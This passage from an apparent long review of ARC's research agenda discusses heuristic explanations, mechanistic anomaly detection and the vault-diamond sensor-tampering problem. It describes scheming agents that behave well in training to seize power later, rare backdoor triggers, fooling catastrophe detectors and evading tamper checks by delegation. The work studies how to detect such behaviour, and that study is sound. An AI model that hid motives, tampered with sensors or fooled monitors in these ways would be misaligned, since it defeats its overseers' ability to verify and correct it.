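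E_c[(G − E_x[M(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(*c*, *x*)]

Here M is the network, and the right-hand side is the squared error expected from running it on 1/ε² random inputs. G may use about as much computing power as those runs. If ε is 0.01, there are 10,000 runs. For a yes/no output that is "yes" 99.9% of the time, G's typical error could then be no more than about 0.0003.

In the vault, the context *c* could be the building's layout and the robber's tools, with the predictor standing in for the world so that M is a program. Forty yes/no details would give about a trillion contexts, too many to list a success rate for each, so the explanation would have to describe what makes the agent's plans work. But it might describe a search that finds good footage in every layout, whether or not the diamond stays in place.

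### Three objectives compared

ARC has considered three facts to explain, each of which could direct the search. The first is that the model predicts the next word of a text with low loss, and the second is that the agent succeeds on camera. The third is that a catastrophe detector, a trusted system that judges whether an action is catastrophic, never fires.

| Fact to explain | What earns credit | What the search ignores | When it becomes available |
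|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the next word well | Grammar, facts, reasoning and anything else that helps to predict text | Whether any of this matters to the diamond | From the start of training |
| The cameras show a safe diamond | How the agent notices robbers and picks defences, and why the defences work | Harm that the cameras can't show, and abilities that the agent never uses in the clean episodes | When the agent starts to act in the vault |
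| The catastrophe detector never fires | Whatever keeps the agent's actions from being catastrophic, including rare conditions that could change them | Harmless mistakes, and any harm that the detector can't recognise | When the agent starts to act and the owners have a detector they trust |

The fact about text is the broadest, but it doesn't direct the search toward the vault over unrelated text such as poetry. The detector is closest to what the owners fear, but they need to have one. The fact about the cameras falls between the two. It concerns the right task and requires only ordinary equipment, but an agent could empty the owners' bank account without changing what the cameras show.

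### Explaining a model before it guards anything

Developers first train a large model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, probably still takes most of the computing power. They then train the model for particular jobs, such as guarding a vault, in a shorter stage called post-training.

ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the model, so the work has to begin during pre-training, when there is no vault or camera. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC planned to start by explaining why the model predicts text well. This general explanation would have to be rich enough that post-training could easily turn it into an explanation of any particular behaviour, such as keeping the diamond on camera.

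Matolcsi agrees that this could work in theory. Predicting text gives a model general abilities, and a little post-training can direct them to a specific job, so perhaps an explanation of those abilities could also be adapted to the job with a little more work. But ARC would then have to explain all the model's abilities before knowing which ones mattered, which Matolcsi finds very daunting.

The comparison is weaker when the budget is limited. Post-training starts with the whole model, including abilities that did little to improve its predictions of text, but the explanation covers only what the search has found. For example, the model might have learned to tell whether anyone is watching it. This might improve its predictions on only a few texts, so a search that rewards explaining text prediction might never find it, even though the ability could determine what the agent does in the vault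 at night.

The search would then have to explain this ability from scratch during post-training, with much less computing power. If pre-training took 95% of the total computing power and the explanation budget were 10% of each stage, only a twentieth of that budget would remain for the vault.

Hilton has suggested carrying out the conversion in two steps. Researchers would first look for the best explanation of the model's measured training loss, which should encourage a rich account of the model's general behaviour. They would then fine-tune the explanation by continuing the search with an objective that focuses on the rare situations in which a particular bad outcome might occur.

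One reader pointed out that the new explanation would then take only as much effort as the parts it added to the general one. For instance, if the general explanation already covered how the model recognises people and doors, an account of how it responds to robbers could reuse that part. Hilton presented fine-tuning as a possible approach. At the time, ARC was also considering other objectives for events too rare to find by sampling.

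Fine-tuning an explanation requires a general explanation to start from, and a developer might not have one. By the time ARC's method is ready, a company may be post-training a model it pre-trained years earlier, when nobody was building an explanation. Matolcsi believes ARC accepts that this could make the plan fail. ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Tracing a verdict back through the agent

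Much of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last half-year there assumed that a reliable catastrophe detector existed. ARC's example is a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether another model is doing anything suspicious. If such a detector were as fast as the agent, the owners could check every action and block the bad ones without needing an explanation. ARC therefore also assumes that the detector is too slow to run on every action.

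A detector like this might be possible. The owners could have a weaker model they trust and a stronger one they don't. With enough time to think about each case, the weaker model might correctly judge the stronger one's quick decisions. Matolcsi points out that nobody knows how much smarter a model becomes by thinking for longer. It is also unclear whether a trusted model stays trustworthy when many copies of it debate for a very long time. ARC hoped to learn from the assumption and later do without it.

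The plan is to treat the agent and the detector as one large program. The program takes the agent's input, computes the agent's action, runs the detector on that action, and outputs 1 for a catastrophe or 0 otherwise. Researchers then ask why the output is so rarely 1. If they could trace the output back through the detector, they would find the parts of the agent that affect it. The search for an explanation would then focus on those parts and skip unrelated ones, such as those used for poetry.

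ARC describes a simple case in which understanding the detector helps. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold, and each holds for one action in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole actions would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition separately takes about three million in total. In a vault, the conditions might be that the door is open, the alarm is off and nobody is watching. The search would only need to explain how the agent affects those three things.

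Real detectors won't be that simple, and nobody has a method for tracing verdicts back through one. Matolcsi felt that having a detector brought ARC hardly any closer to solving capacity allocation.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* uses chess to show why the tracing may fail. The trusted system is minimax, an algorithm that examines every possible continuation of the game and so takes an astronomical amount of time. The agent is a neural network that plays very well and fast, using whatever patterns it has learned. The two often choose the same move, and researchers would like to know when the network is about to play badly on purpose. But Matolcsi can't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of minimax, because they choose moves so differently.

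A trusted model that reasons step by step in writing poses a similar problem if the agent answers in a single pass through its network. If either model uses the web or human help, the reason they agree will also depend on facts outside both models. Researchers then have to decide which of those facts to explain, and the detector was meant to make that kind of decision for them.

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano has since described a different way to handle chess. Researchers would need an explanation of each program to predict how often one beats the other. Training would produce the explanation of a neural network, while a person would write the explanation of a hand-coded program such as minimax. ARC conjectures that writing it would not be much harder than designing the program. Researchers would not have to match the two programs part by part, but they would still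 need a full explanation of the detector.

Rare triggers are a further problem. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi discusses an old example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, and then tries to seize power. Those factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any realistic collection of test inputs. Matolcsi worries that if developers trained the AI to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, this trigger's contribution to the estimate would be too small to distinguish from noise.

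The same would probably happen to the search for an explanation. Explaining the trigger would hardly change the estimated rate of catastrophes, so the search would gain almost nothing from it. ARC recognises this problem and wants to test models on distributions of inputs that include such triggers, even if nobody can produce an actual example.

ARC acknowledges that an agent smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it, and compares the detector to the vault's cameras. It hopes to make the detector robust enough that an agent can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. Even then, the detector might not fire either because there was nothing to detect or because the agent fooled it, and the owners would need to know which, as they do when the cameras show a diamond. The detector is more reliable than a camera, but an explanation of why it did not fire would have to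 meet the same standard.

### Whether a hidden motive earns credit

Suppose two agents take exactly the same actions in every clean episode. One wants to protect the diamond, while the other wants power and protects the diamond only because it is in training and would be caught if it did anything else. The owners badly need a different explanation for each agent. The dispute is about whether anything would lead a search on clean data to find the difference.

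If the score depended only on behaviour, it might not favour the agent's real motive. Suppose the record contains 20 kinds of robbery, and describing the agent's response to each one separately takes 10 bits, or 200 bits in total. The statement "it wants power, and good behaviour helps it get power" might predict all 20 responses in 60 bits, saving 140. But "it wants to protect the diamond" might make the same predictions in only 50 bits, so the score would favour the innocent motive even for an agent that wants power.

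ARC changes this by requiring the explanation to derive the behaviour from the weights. Mark Xu described the standard example to Filan as an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. In training the answer is always no. The AI's good behaviour depends on that answer, just as the behaviour in Xu's other example depended on the date, so a derivation has to include the answer.

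Suppose the agent behaves well when the check comes out "no" and steals the diamond when it comes out "yes". If the explanation mentions the check but not how it comes out, the estimator might treat both answers as equally likely and so predict theft in half of all episodes. Over 1,000 episodes without a theft, that leaves 1,000 bits of surprise. Explaining why the answer was always "no" would remove nearly all of that surprise. The search would therefore strongly favor explaining the check, even though every episode went well.

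The explanation wouldn't have to name the motive, a point Christiano makes about chess in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*. If someone asked how likely a program was to win, ARC's system would give a lower estimate for games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation would include the mechanisms through which trying leads to victory. The system would never report that the program wasn't trying to win, and the word "trying" would never appear in its output.

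Christiano expects the same of an attempt to seize power. The owners could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that estimate should jump when the attempt begins. This would not work if the AI could take over so thoroughly that even an investigation would find nothing.

The calculation depends on the check being active in every episode. A different agent might have ordinary habits of guarding the diamond and a separate routine for stealing it that stays off throughout training. A heuristic explanation assumes by default that nothing interferes with the mechanisms it describes. The estimator would therefore predict good behaviour correctly even if the explanation left out the routine, and the search would gain nothing by including it. The owners might still notice if the routine later produced a picture, because the explanation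 wouldn't cover that picture. But they couldn't use the explanation to estimate how likely the routine was to switch on.

Matolcsi wanted the search to find the AI's motive as well. In a suitable language for explanations, the claim "the AI behaves nicely in tests" would break down easily into "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice in tests helps it get power". The search would score better by finding those two claims whenever they were true. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted that one was possible.

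The commenter who compared explanation with training thought the right loss would determine where explanation effort goes. A search run in parallel with gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would have to explain any good behaviour the model reached by reasoning.

Matolcsi was still unconvinced. Training can be seen as combining a preference for simple models with evidence from the data, so it isn't very surprising that it divides a model's capacity sensibly, though Matolcsi is still surprised by how well this works in practice. But a preference for simple models doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, and developers have to accept that risk. An explanation must reliably account for scheming, which doesn't improve performance or make the explanation simpler, without wasting effort on the countless other things that don't affect performance.

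Matolcsi and the commenter may have different kinds of scheming in mind. The commenter's argument is strongest for an agent that behaves well because it reasons about being caught, since that reasoning contributes to its performance in training and a derivation from the weights has to include it. Matolcsi's objection applies better to a motive that has no effect on the agent's actions during training. Nobody has built a search that could show which kind of scheming it would find.

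Finding the motive could also make the explanation too broad. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* observes that a schemer always does whatever will help it gain power. If that were the whole explanation of its good behaviour, it would also cover a later betrayal of its owners. For anomaly detection, the explanation needs to include the more specific fact that good behaviour was what helped the schemer gain power in training.

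### Explaining the whole model instead

ARC now thinks it may not need capacity allocation for models, according to the 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. For each model, ARC hopes to build a single explanation that would capture everything training put into the weights, so ARC would not have to choose what to explain.

A model's behaviour also includes many details with no particular structure. ARC doesn't want these in the explanation. The estimator would handle them when someone asked a question, and more computing power would make its answer more accurate. For a very specific question, it might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. The owners could then use a finished explanation to answer many questions, including why the diamond looks safe on camera, so that question would no longer have to direct the search for an explanation.

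An exhaustive explanation would avoid the choice between poetry and robbers by explaining both. It would also avoid rederiving gravity for a model that never learned it, provided that the search for explanations can distinguish what the model has learned from what is merely true. But this is a much larger task. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks this way, and that it is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does. ARC compares its results on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, accounting for what training adds, to be much harder.

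For now, ARC's work is closest to the first row of the table of objectives. ARC reported in June 2026 that it was concentrating on why models get a low loss and had mostly postponed work on anomaly detection.

Deciding how much capacity to give to facts about the world remains a problem. ARC plans to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, but a fact can matter greatly to safety while barely affecting the average loss. In an example from *Low Probability Estimation*, an AI behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high.

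The true rate depends on how people write, so studying the AI's weights can't determine it. In 2025, ARC held that the estimate needs to include such a connection only if the model has learned it. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it would make the estimates less useful to people who want to know how often an AI will really misbehave. Under the 2026 plan, researchers would also have to learn the connection if they needed it to predict the loss. But if all three properties are so rare, the connection might affect the loss too little to get any attention.

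A commenter under *Returning to ARC* objected more generally that a model's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in that computation matter to people. A complete explanation of the vault agent would cover how it bolts the door and how it scratches the floor on the way there, but it wouldn't show that the owners care about the door and not the floor. Something else has to select the differences that matter, and the commenter argued that formal proposals tend to leave this to a reward function or a catastrophe detector, in the hope that it selects well.

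The same commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system accessed data it shouldn't have. The vault is closer to this kind of case, because its owners have already decided that they care about one object in one room, and they use the camera question to express that choice mathematically. The objection is stronger for an AI that has to do what people want in general.

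People already make such choices by hand when they study current models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change in the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies what happens inside neural networks. The team used to focus mainly on understanding models completely. It now puts more effort into questions that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as how to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. It also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

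Researchers can use an incident to work out where to look, but nobody would report a successful fake in the vault as an incident. The owners would need a question that leads them to the diamond even when the footage looks normal. Christiano still hopes to identify the diamond as whatever causes the regular patterns in the footage. He has some ideas about why that should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

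## Checking a new case against the explanation

When Mark Xu explained anomaly detection to Filan, he began with a factory that catches faulty parts without a list of every possible fault. It measures each part and rejects any that are far from the average on several measurements. This method would not help the vault's owners, because a good forger gives a faked picture ordinary measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead compares how a new picture came about with how the pictures in the clean training set came about. If the usual bolted door keeps out a robber dressed as a clown, the footage is strange but is not an anomaly in this sense. Footage that looks like any other quiet night could still be an anomaly if it came about in a different way.

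### What the usual reasons predict

ARC states the check in terms of the heuristic estimator G. Let M be the model and L(*x*, M(*x*)) its loss on an input *x*. For the vault's predictor, the loss could be 0 if the forecast shows a safe diamond and 1 if it doesn't. Researchers first look for a set of arguments Π that makes this estimate low, where the average runs over the clean training set:

G(E[L(*x*, M(*x*))] | Π)

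A low value means that Π accounts for the diamond usually looking safe. Then a new case *x*′ arrives, and the diamond looks safe again. The program estimates the loss on this one case:

G(L(*x*′, M(*x*′)) | Π)

The owners can see the picture, so they already know that the true loss is 0. They want to know whether Π alone gives the same result. If the loss estimated from Π is low, the usual reasons are enough to explain the picture. If it is high, something outside Π produced the picture, and the program flags the case.

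Suppose Π consists of three facts: a bolted door usually stops a robber, a diamond that nobody takes stays on its pedestal, and the cameras record light from whatever is on the pedestal. In the lock plan, these facts lead to a picture of a diamond, so the estimated loss is close to 0. In the screen plan, the door is open, so the same facts lead to a theft and a picture of an empty pedestal, and the estimated loss is close to 1 even though the forecast shows a diamond.

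For very simple explanations, the program only has to check whether the events they mention happened. For example, the explanation of the two sensors in the Game of Life is that a glider appears and nothing gets in its way. Given a new pair of signals, the program can check the grid for both. ARC is tentatively optimistic that a similar check is possible for explanations built from covariances, but it isn't obvious that one exists for heuristic explanations in general.

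In 2026 an ARC researcher admitted that they couldn't say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and doubted that any colleague could either. ARC's verdicts on particular thefts are therefore predictions about a program that doesn't exist yet.

### Three thefts

For a predictor that simulates physics, the usual explanation of a steady picture is that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement under everyday disturbances. This explanation fails for the swap between two video frames, and the Alignment Research Center describes two other thefts for which it fails at different points.

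| Theft | What the usual explanation requires | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| The robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames | The arrangement of atoms on the pedestal barely changes | The arrangement changes, and the robber has designed the new one to reflect light in the same way |
| The robber tampers with the camera | The camera records light from the diamond | The picture comes from somewhere else |
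| The robber leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom | The arrangement lasts because only small disturbances reach it | A huge disturbance removes every atom, and careful engineering restores the arrangement |

In the third theft, nobody could tell the new diamond from the old one by examining it. The explanation still fails, because it depends on why the arrangement stayed the same. ARC reaches the same verdict in a discussion of an atomic copy of a strawberry. The writer first took this for a bug but later became convinced that it was right. A person who asks an AI to move them across town would not want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination.

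Damage followed by repair is less clear. If a robot smashes a strawberry on the way to the plate and then rebuilds it, the strawberry looks right because of the rebuilding, so ARC's method would normally not count it as a strawberry. ARC says the rebuilt strawberry should ideally count if and only if the smashed one would have, and people can decide that when they define what they are looking for. The vault's owners would face the same choice if a robber cracked the diamond and the agent mended it.

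These verdicts are easy to reach when the predictor simulates atoms, because the program can check in the simulation whether the atoms moved. For an agent in a real vault, the program can't check the pedestal itself, so it has to rely on a model's representation of it.

### Leaving parts of the explanation out

A complete explanation of why the diamond looks safe may contain thousands of mechanisms, including the small chance of tampering in training. That explanation would also cover the screen plan, so the check would miss the plan. The owners can't delete the part about tampering, because nothing in the explanation labels it.

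The Alignment Research Center proposes a cautious way around this. It relies on ε, the owners' upper limit on the probability of tampering or any other bad reason. The program considers sub-explanations, which keep only some of the mechanisms. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern in the training set. The program flags a new picture if any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to explain it.

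The search is this wide because the owners don't know which mechanisms are good. They do know that the complete set of good mechanisms leaves out at most ε, so that set must be one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. If only tampering can explain a picture, the set of good mechanisms fails to explain it, and the search will find that failure.

An invented example with four separate causes shows how much depends on ε. The diamond looks safe with a total probability of 0.99903, and otherwise the cameras show that it is missing.

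| Why the diamond looks safe | Probability | Result if ε = 0.0001 | Result if ε = 0.000015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.90 | No alarm | No alarm |
| The lock stops a thief | 0.099 | No alarm | No alarm |
| A rare defence stops a thief | 0.00002 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.00001 | Alarm | Alarm |

If ε is 0.0001, a plausibly good sub-explanation may leave out causes with a total probability of up to 0.0001 × 0.99903, or just under 0.0001. The rare defence and the tampering together have a probability of 0.00003, so a sub-explanation can omit either or both. The program therefore flags every picture that results from the rare defence, even though the diamond is safe.

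If ε is 0.000015, the limit falls to just under 0.000015. Tampering still fits under the limit but the rare defence doesn't, so every plausibly good sub-explanation has to keep the rare defence. The program now flags only tampering, which is what the owners want. If they lowered ε below 0.00001, every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to keep tampering too, and the screen plan would pass.

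The owners therefore need an ε between about 0.00001 and 0.00002, but they don't know either bound. If they aren't sure how rare tampering is, a larger ε is safer, though it causes more false alarms.

No choice of ε helps with a defence that never came up in training. If the explanation omits the defence, no sub-explanation can account for the camera image. If the explanation includes it with a probability of, say, one in a hundred million, any ε large enough to catch tampering also allows a sub-explanation that leaves the defence out.

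In this example, each picture has a single cause, so a sub-explanation explains either all of the picture or none of it. In general, a sub-explanation might explain only part of an effect. The program would then calculate how much of the effect each plausibly good sub-explanation explains and use the smallest amount.

ARC's earlier, less complicated idea was to look for the simplest argument that explains nearly all of the training pattern and hope that it omits rare causes such as tampering. ARC thinks this works better than other methods that rely on simplicity, but not always, so it moved on to searching through sub-explanations.

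### Why a selection can't pick out single cases

The test depends heavily on which sub-explanations the program may consider. Suppose a thief comes to the vault when the dust on the camera lens forms a pattern that appears in one episode in a million, and the lock stops the thief as usual. Somebody could split the mechanism "the lock stops a thief" into two mechanisms, one for episodes with this dust pattern and one for episodes without it.

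A sub-explanation that keeps only the second half loses at most a millionth of the training pattern, so it is plausibly good. But it doesn't cover this night, so the program raises an alarm. The program would flag every new episode, because each one has some rare feature like this.

Proofs allow such divisions. ARC notes that one can prove a result is common by proving that some condition is common and that the result follows from it, even if the second step never uses the condition. ARC hopes to rule this out in one of two ways. The program could detect that the argument about the lock never uses the dust, and apply the argument to the dusty night too. Or it could fix one explanation at the start and only remove parts of it, in which case an explanation that never mentions dust would have no part about dusty nights to remove.

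Unnecessary alarms can still occur when the parts are fixed in advance. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ε is one in a billion, but a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place. Each contributes so little that a sub-explanation can leave it out, so the program can't tell any one of them from tampering. ARC considers this problem manageable. The owners could make tampering rarer in training and then use a smaller ε. Or they could ask the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons appear about as often as they did in training. A sub-explanation that omitted one mechanism would then still explain nearly all of that range.

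Xu gave Filan a more hopeful estimate for new cases from the same process as the training episodes. The program could keep a list of the mechanisms it has seen and flag anything else. With a million clean episodes, Xu expects false alarms in roughly one new case in a million, since a more common mechanism would probably have appeared already. This works if a fairly small number of mechanisms produce almost all the pictures. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, a million episodes would reveal at most a thousandth of them, and nearly every new picture would set off the alarm.

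Whether the program flags a new case therefore depends largely on how general the mechanisms are. In Xu's example, a model has learned to add. If it uses the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen, the program should not flag the result. Likewise, the door might stop thieves of any height by the same mechanism. But nobody has a precise rule for when two events share a mechanism.

### A defence nobody has seen before

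The most serious false alarms occur when the agent protects the diamond in a new way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines an agent whose training data contains no robberies, but which later stops a robber with a clever defence. The defence and camera tampering are both new reasons for the diamond to look safe. ARC's method can probably distinguish the two, but it may also distinguish the defence from an ordinary quiet night, in which case it flags the defence as just as suspicious as the tampering.

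Adding robberies to the training set helps only with the kinds of robbery that the owners think of. In Matolcsi's example, the robber sends a swarm of nanobots, microscopic robots that appeared in no training episode. The agent builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which drops back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can find a rule that says the diamond stayed "for the usual reason" in this case but not in cases of camera tampering.

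Researchers at ARC agreed that the method would flag cases like the nanobots, but had different views on how often such cases would come up. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected alarms only for more outlandish events. Matolcsi also wondered whether they really disagreed, since nobody had an actual algorithm. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton named false alarms as one of the three biggest objections.

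Even a harmless change in the world can cause a false alarm. Xu discussed a model whose training data all came from before 2023. If the model's good behaviour depended in some way on the date, as in the day-50 example, the program would flag it in 2024 even though nothing was wrong.

If false alarms are rare, the owners could tolerate them. Xu suggested that people could inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the list of known ones. That suits a world that changes slowly and an agent that doesn't need tricks people don't understand. It suits the vault less well, because an inspector who can't follow the plan has only the sensors to go by, and the owners want the program because they can't trust the sensors. There may also be no time to inspect a case during a robbery.

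The alarm could still be useful with no way to recognise good surprises. The Alignment Research Center points out that an agent can use plans no human could understand, as long as the last part of the chain, from the diamond to the picture, works as it did in training. For purposes other than the vault, flagging every unfamiliar case for a closer look may be enough.

There is also an easier version of the problem, which ARC calls safe distillation. Here the owners have a slow model *s* that they trust, and a fast model *f* that they don't. The two give similar outputs in training, and Π explains why. On a new case, the program estimates what the slow model would have done, without running it:

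G(*s*(*x*′) | Π, the record of what *f* computed on *x*′)

An unfamiliar defence would not raise an alarm if the slow model would have chosen it too. This gives the owners an exact standard for what counts as a problem, but only if they already have a guard they can trust.

It is also hard to say whether an agent that guards the diamond faithfully for years and then steals it is using a new mechanism. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the program would classify the betrayal as new. The agent always decided to behave well in training, so a sub-explanation can hold that decision fixed and still explain the whole record, but it can't explain what the agent does once the decision changes. However, if the agent's hidden motive was always to gain power, it steals the diamond for the same reason it used to guard it. Matolcsi adds that such an agent may already have done small, unnoticed harm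 in training, so even its harmful acts wouldn't be entirely new. A program that raises an alarm when any one sub-explanation fails will tend to classify the betrayal as new, but for the same reason it also flags the nanobot defence.

### Finding the diamond with two sensors

The owners care how the camera came to show a safe diamond, but not how the diamond came to be safe. As Xu told Filan, they want the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason".

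Xu first suggested checking only what happens after the agent chooses an action and ignoring how it chose. Filan asked about a case where a devil will take the diamond unless the AI wins a game of chess, but training contained only walls that kept robbers out. Even if the program ignores how the AI plans, the chess game is still part of the reason the diamond stays, and Xu agreed that it is probably a different mechanism from a wall. The program needs a way to start its check at the diamond itself.

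A second sensor might help with this check. The vault's camera and pressure plate normally agree because both respond to the diamond. A quiet night, a locked door and a won chess game can each leave the diamond on its pedestal, and its presence there then causes both readings. When somebody fakes the two readings, the diamond doesn't cause them. The diamond is therefore the latest common cause of the two readings when neither is faked, and ARC proposes to identify it that way.

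The program again looks for a sub-explanation that fails, but each candidate must now meet three conditions. It must explain at least 1 − ε of the training cases in which both sensors looked right. It must also explain why the camera looks right in the new case and, separately, why the plate does. The program raises an alarm if a candidate meets all three conditions but doesn't explain why both sensors look right together.

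Xu gives an example with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. An AI looking for the cheapest way to get good readings pulls the last two, which cost a dollar less than building the wall.

| | Levers 1, 2 and 3 | Levers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the camera looks right | The wall stops the robber, so the diamond stays and appears on camera | Lever 4 sets the camera's reading |
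| Why the plate looks right | The wall stops the robber, so the diamond stays and weighs on the plate | Lever 5 sets the plate's reading |
| Can a candidate leave out why both look right? | No, because the diamond's effect on both sensors explains nearly all of the training pattern | Yes, because two false readings at once were too rare in training to matter |
| Result | No alarm | Alarm |

The wall passes the check even if nobody built one in training. The program has to accept the wall to explain each reading, and once the explanation includes the diamond, the training pattern determines the rest.

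Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a diamond in one episode in 1,000, and these errors are unrelated. Then both are wrong in one episode in a million. A candidate explanation that ignores these double errors leaves only a millionth of the training pattern unexplained, but it cannot explain why the two readings agree when the AI pulls levers 4 and 5.

Anyone who knows that the camera looks right and that the plate looks right can deduce that both do, so it sounds absurd to explain the first two facts without explaining the third. Xu hopes the estimator doesn't have to make such deductions, because it treats the sensors as unrelated unless an argument connects them. ARC also acknowledges that it isn't clear what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, since a correlation is a fact about many cases. ARC thinks its methods for tracking covariances can give this a meaning, but doesn't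 know whether other kinds of explanation can.

Filan objected that if a very capable AI tries to make both sensors show a diamond, they will, so its intention is a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that an explanation needs more detail than that, because the AI still has to do something to each sensor, and the program can separate those steps. Xu still found the question confusing, partly because an AI that always aimed at good readings would have done so in training too, and the owners would then need some other way to know that the training set was clean. One possibility is to compare the agent with one that has random weights, which could not carry out a coherent plan to fool anybody. Xu thought the matter was simpler for a predictor than for an agent.

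The method also assumes that the sensors share no step between the diamond and their readings. If both readings came from a single control box that first decided whether a diamond was present, the latest common cause would be the box's decision, and a robber who fooled the box would pass the test. Separate sensors with separate wiring avoid this, but the owners have to know the wiring well enough to be sure it is separate.

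A perfect replica is a hard case because the object on the pedestal really reflects light and presses on the plate. ARC's discussion of strawberries suggests an answer. In training, the right look and the right weight go together because both belong to the original diamond, whereas with a replica they go together because somebody copied both. A candidate could include the copied surface and weight but omit the reason the copier reproduced them together, and the program would then raise an alarm. We don't know whether a real explanation would allow this separation.

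Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research describe a related check on a predictor in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They imagine a program that has an explanation of how the predictor works on clean cases but no concept of a diamond. The program follows the computation that leads to one sensor's reading, then tries to deduce the other readings. In an honest case, it recognises the computation that determines whether the diamond is there, and deduces that the other sensors will agree. It can't deduce the other readings in a faked case, because the computation is unfamiliar.

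This requires the predictor to determine once whether the diamond is there, and then use that answer for every sensor. Roger and colleagues warn that a predictor might handle unfamiliar cases with entirely different mechanisms. The program would then fail to recognise honest cases too, and would again treat the nanobot defence as suspicious.

If the vault has five cameras and the AI installs a sixth, Xu expects the check to ignore the new one. To include it, the owners would have to record a new clean training set in which all six cameras showed what was really there, perhaps using the first five to confirm this. They could replace their sensors gradually this way, but replacing them all at once would leave nothing to check the new ones against.

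### Removing parts of the plan

Another proposed repair relies on half-finished tampering tending to be visible, rather than on what was normal in training. If an AI fakes the feed from only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it bolts only half the doors, the robber may get the diamond, but all the sensors will show that it is gone.

The owners could therefore remove some of the actions from a proposed plan and use the predictor to find out what the sensors would show. If any shortened plan led to conflicting sensor readings, they would reject the original. The nanobot defence should pass this test. With half of the agent's swarm missing, the robber might escape with the diamond, but the camera and the plate would then both show that it was gone.

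Roger and colleagues wrote two short test programs that show the difference. In both, the vault is a list that starts with one item, a diamond. A guard acts on the list, then a robber removes the last item. The three readings are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents.

| | Honest guard | Tampering guard |
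|---|---|---|
| What the guard does | Adds a piece of shiny glass after the diamond | Puts a rock as hard as diamond in front of the diamond, fixes the shine reading, and fixes the printed contents |
| What the robber takes | The glass | The diamond |
| What the readings show | A diamond on all three | A diamond on all three |
| After removing one action | Without the glass, the robber takes the diamond and all three readings show a loss | Without the fixed shine reading, shine shows a loss while hardness and the printed contents look right |

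Roger and colleagues are unsure how to use this pattern well, or whether the idea is fully coherent. Some tampering might leave no trace when it fails. For example, a single command that replaced every reading would fool either all the sensors or none, so removing it would never make them disagree. Removing an action from an honest plan can also make the sensors disagree. If the agent has to keep the lights on, removing that action leaves the camera dark while the plate still registers the diamond's weight.

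The number of shortened plans doubles with each added command, so a plan with 40 commands has 2^40 subsets, about a trillion. Removing one command at a time takes only 40 trials, but an agent that faked every sensor twice would pass all of them. Matolcsi worries less about this than about the other difficulties, since an efficient search can probably find revealing subsets without trying them all.

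A harder case is a robber who plans to take the diamond and fake both sensors to hide the theft. An honest agent protects the diamond, the camera and the plate. If we remove its protection of the diamond and the camera, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the camera but can't reach the still-protected plate. The sensors then disagree, so the test rejects an agent that did everything right. Roger and colleagues point out that the method can't distinguish protecting the sensors from successfully tampering with them, because in both cases a partial failure would leave evidence of tampering. ARC has no solution to this.

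An agent can also avoid the test by delegating. Suppose it pays a firm to fake both sensors. Without the payment, the firm does nothing, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors report the loss. From the outside, this looks the same as an honest guard not turning up. The agent could also avoid the test by building another AI to do the tampering.

ARC's possible answer is for the program to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of the faked readings would include "the firm will fake the camera" and "the firm will fake the plate". If the program removed only one of these, the predicted camera and plate readings would disagree. But the explanation might contain a single goal-based step, "the firm is competent and wants to be paid", which can't be split into separate parts for the camera and the plate.

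This is also the only point where the removal test needs ARC's explanations. Without them, researchers could still delete actions from a plan, or add random noise to a model's internal values, and look for sensors that disagree. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising, but thinks ARC added the idea to its plan after realising that unfamiliar defences would set off the original alarm. Nobody at ARC had worked out how to remove parts of an explanation. An explanation of why the diamond really stayed on its pedestal also relies on gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the sensors would still agree if the program removed that assumption.

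## Whether such explanations can be found

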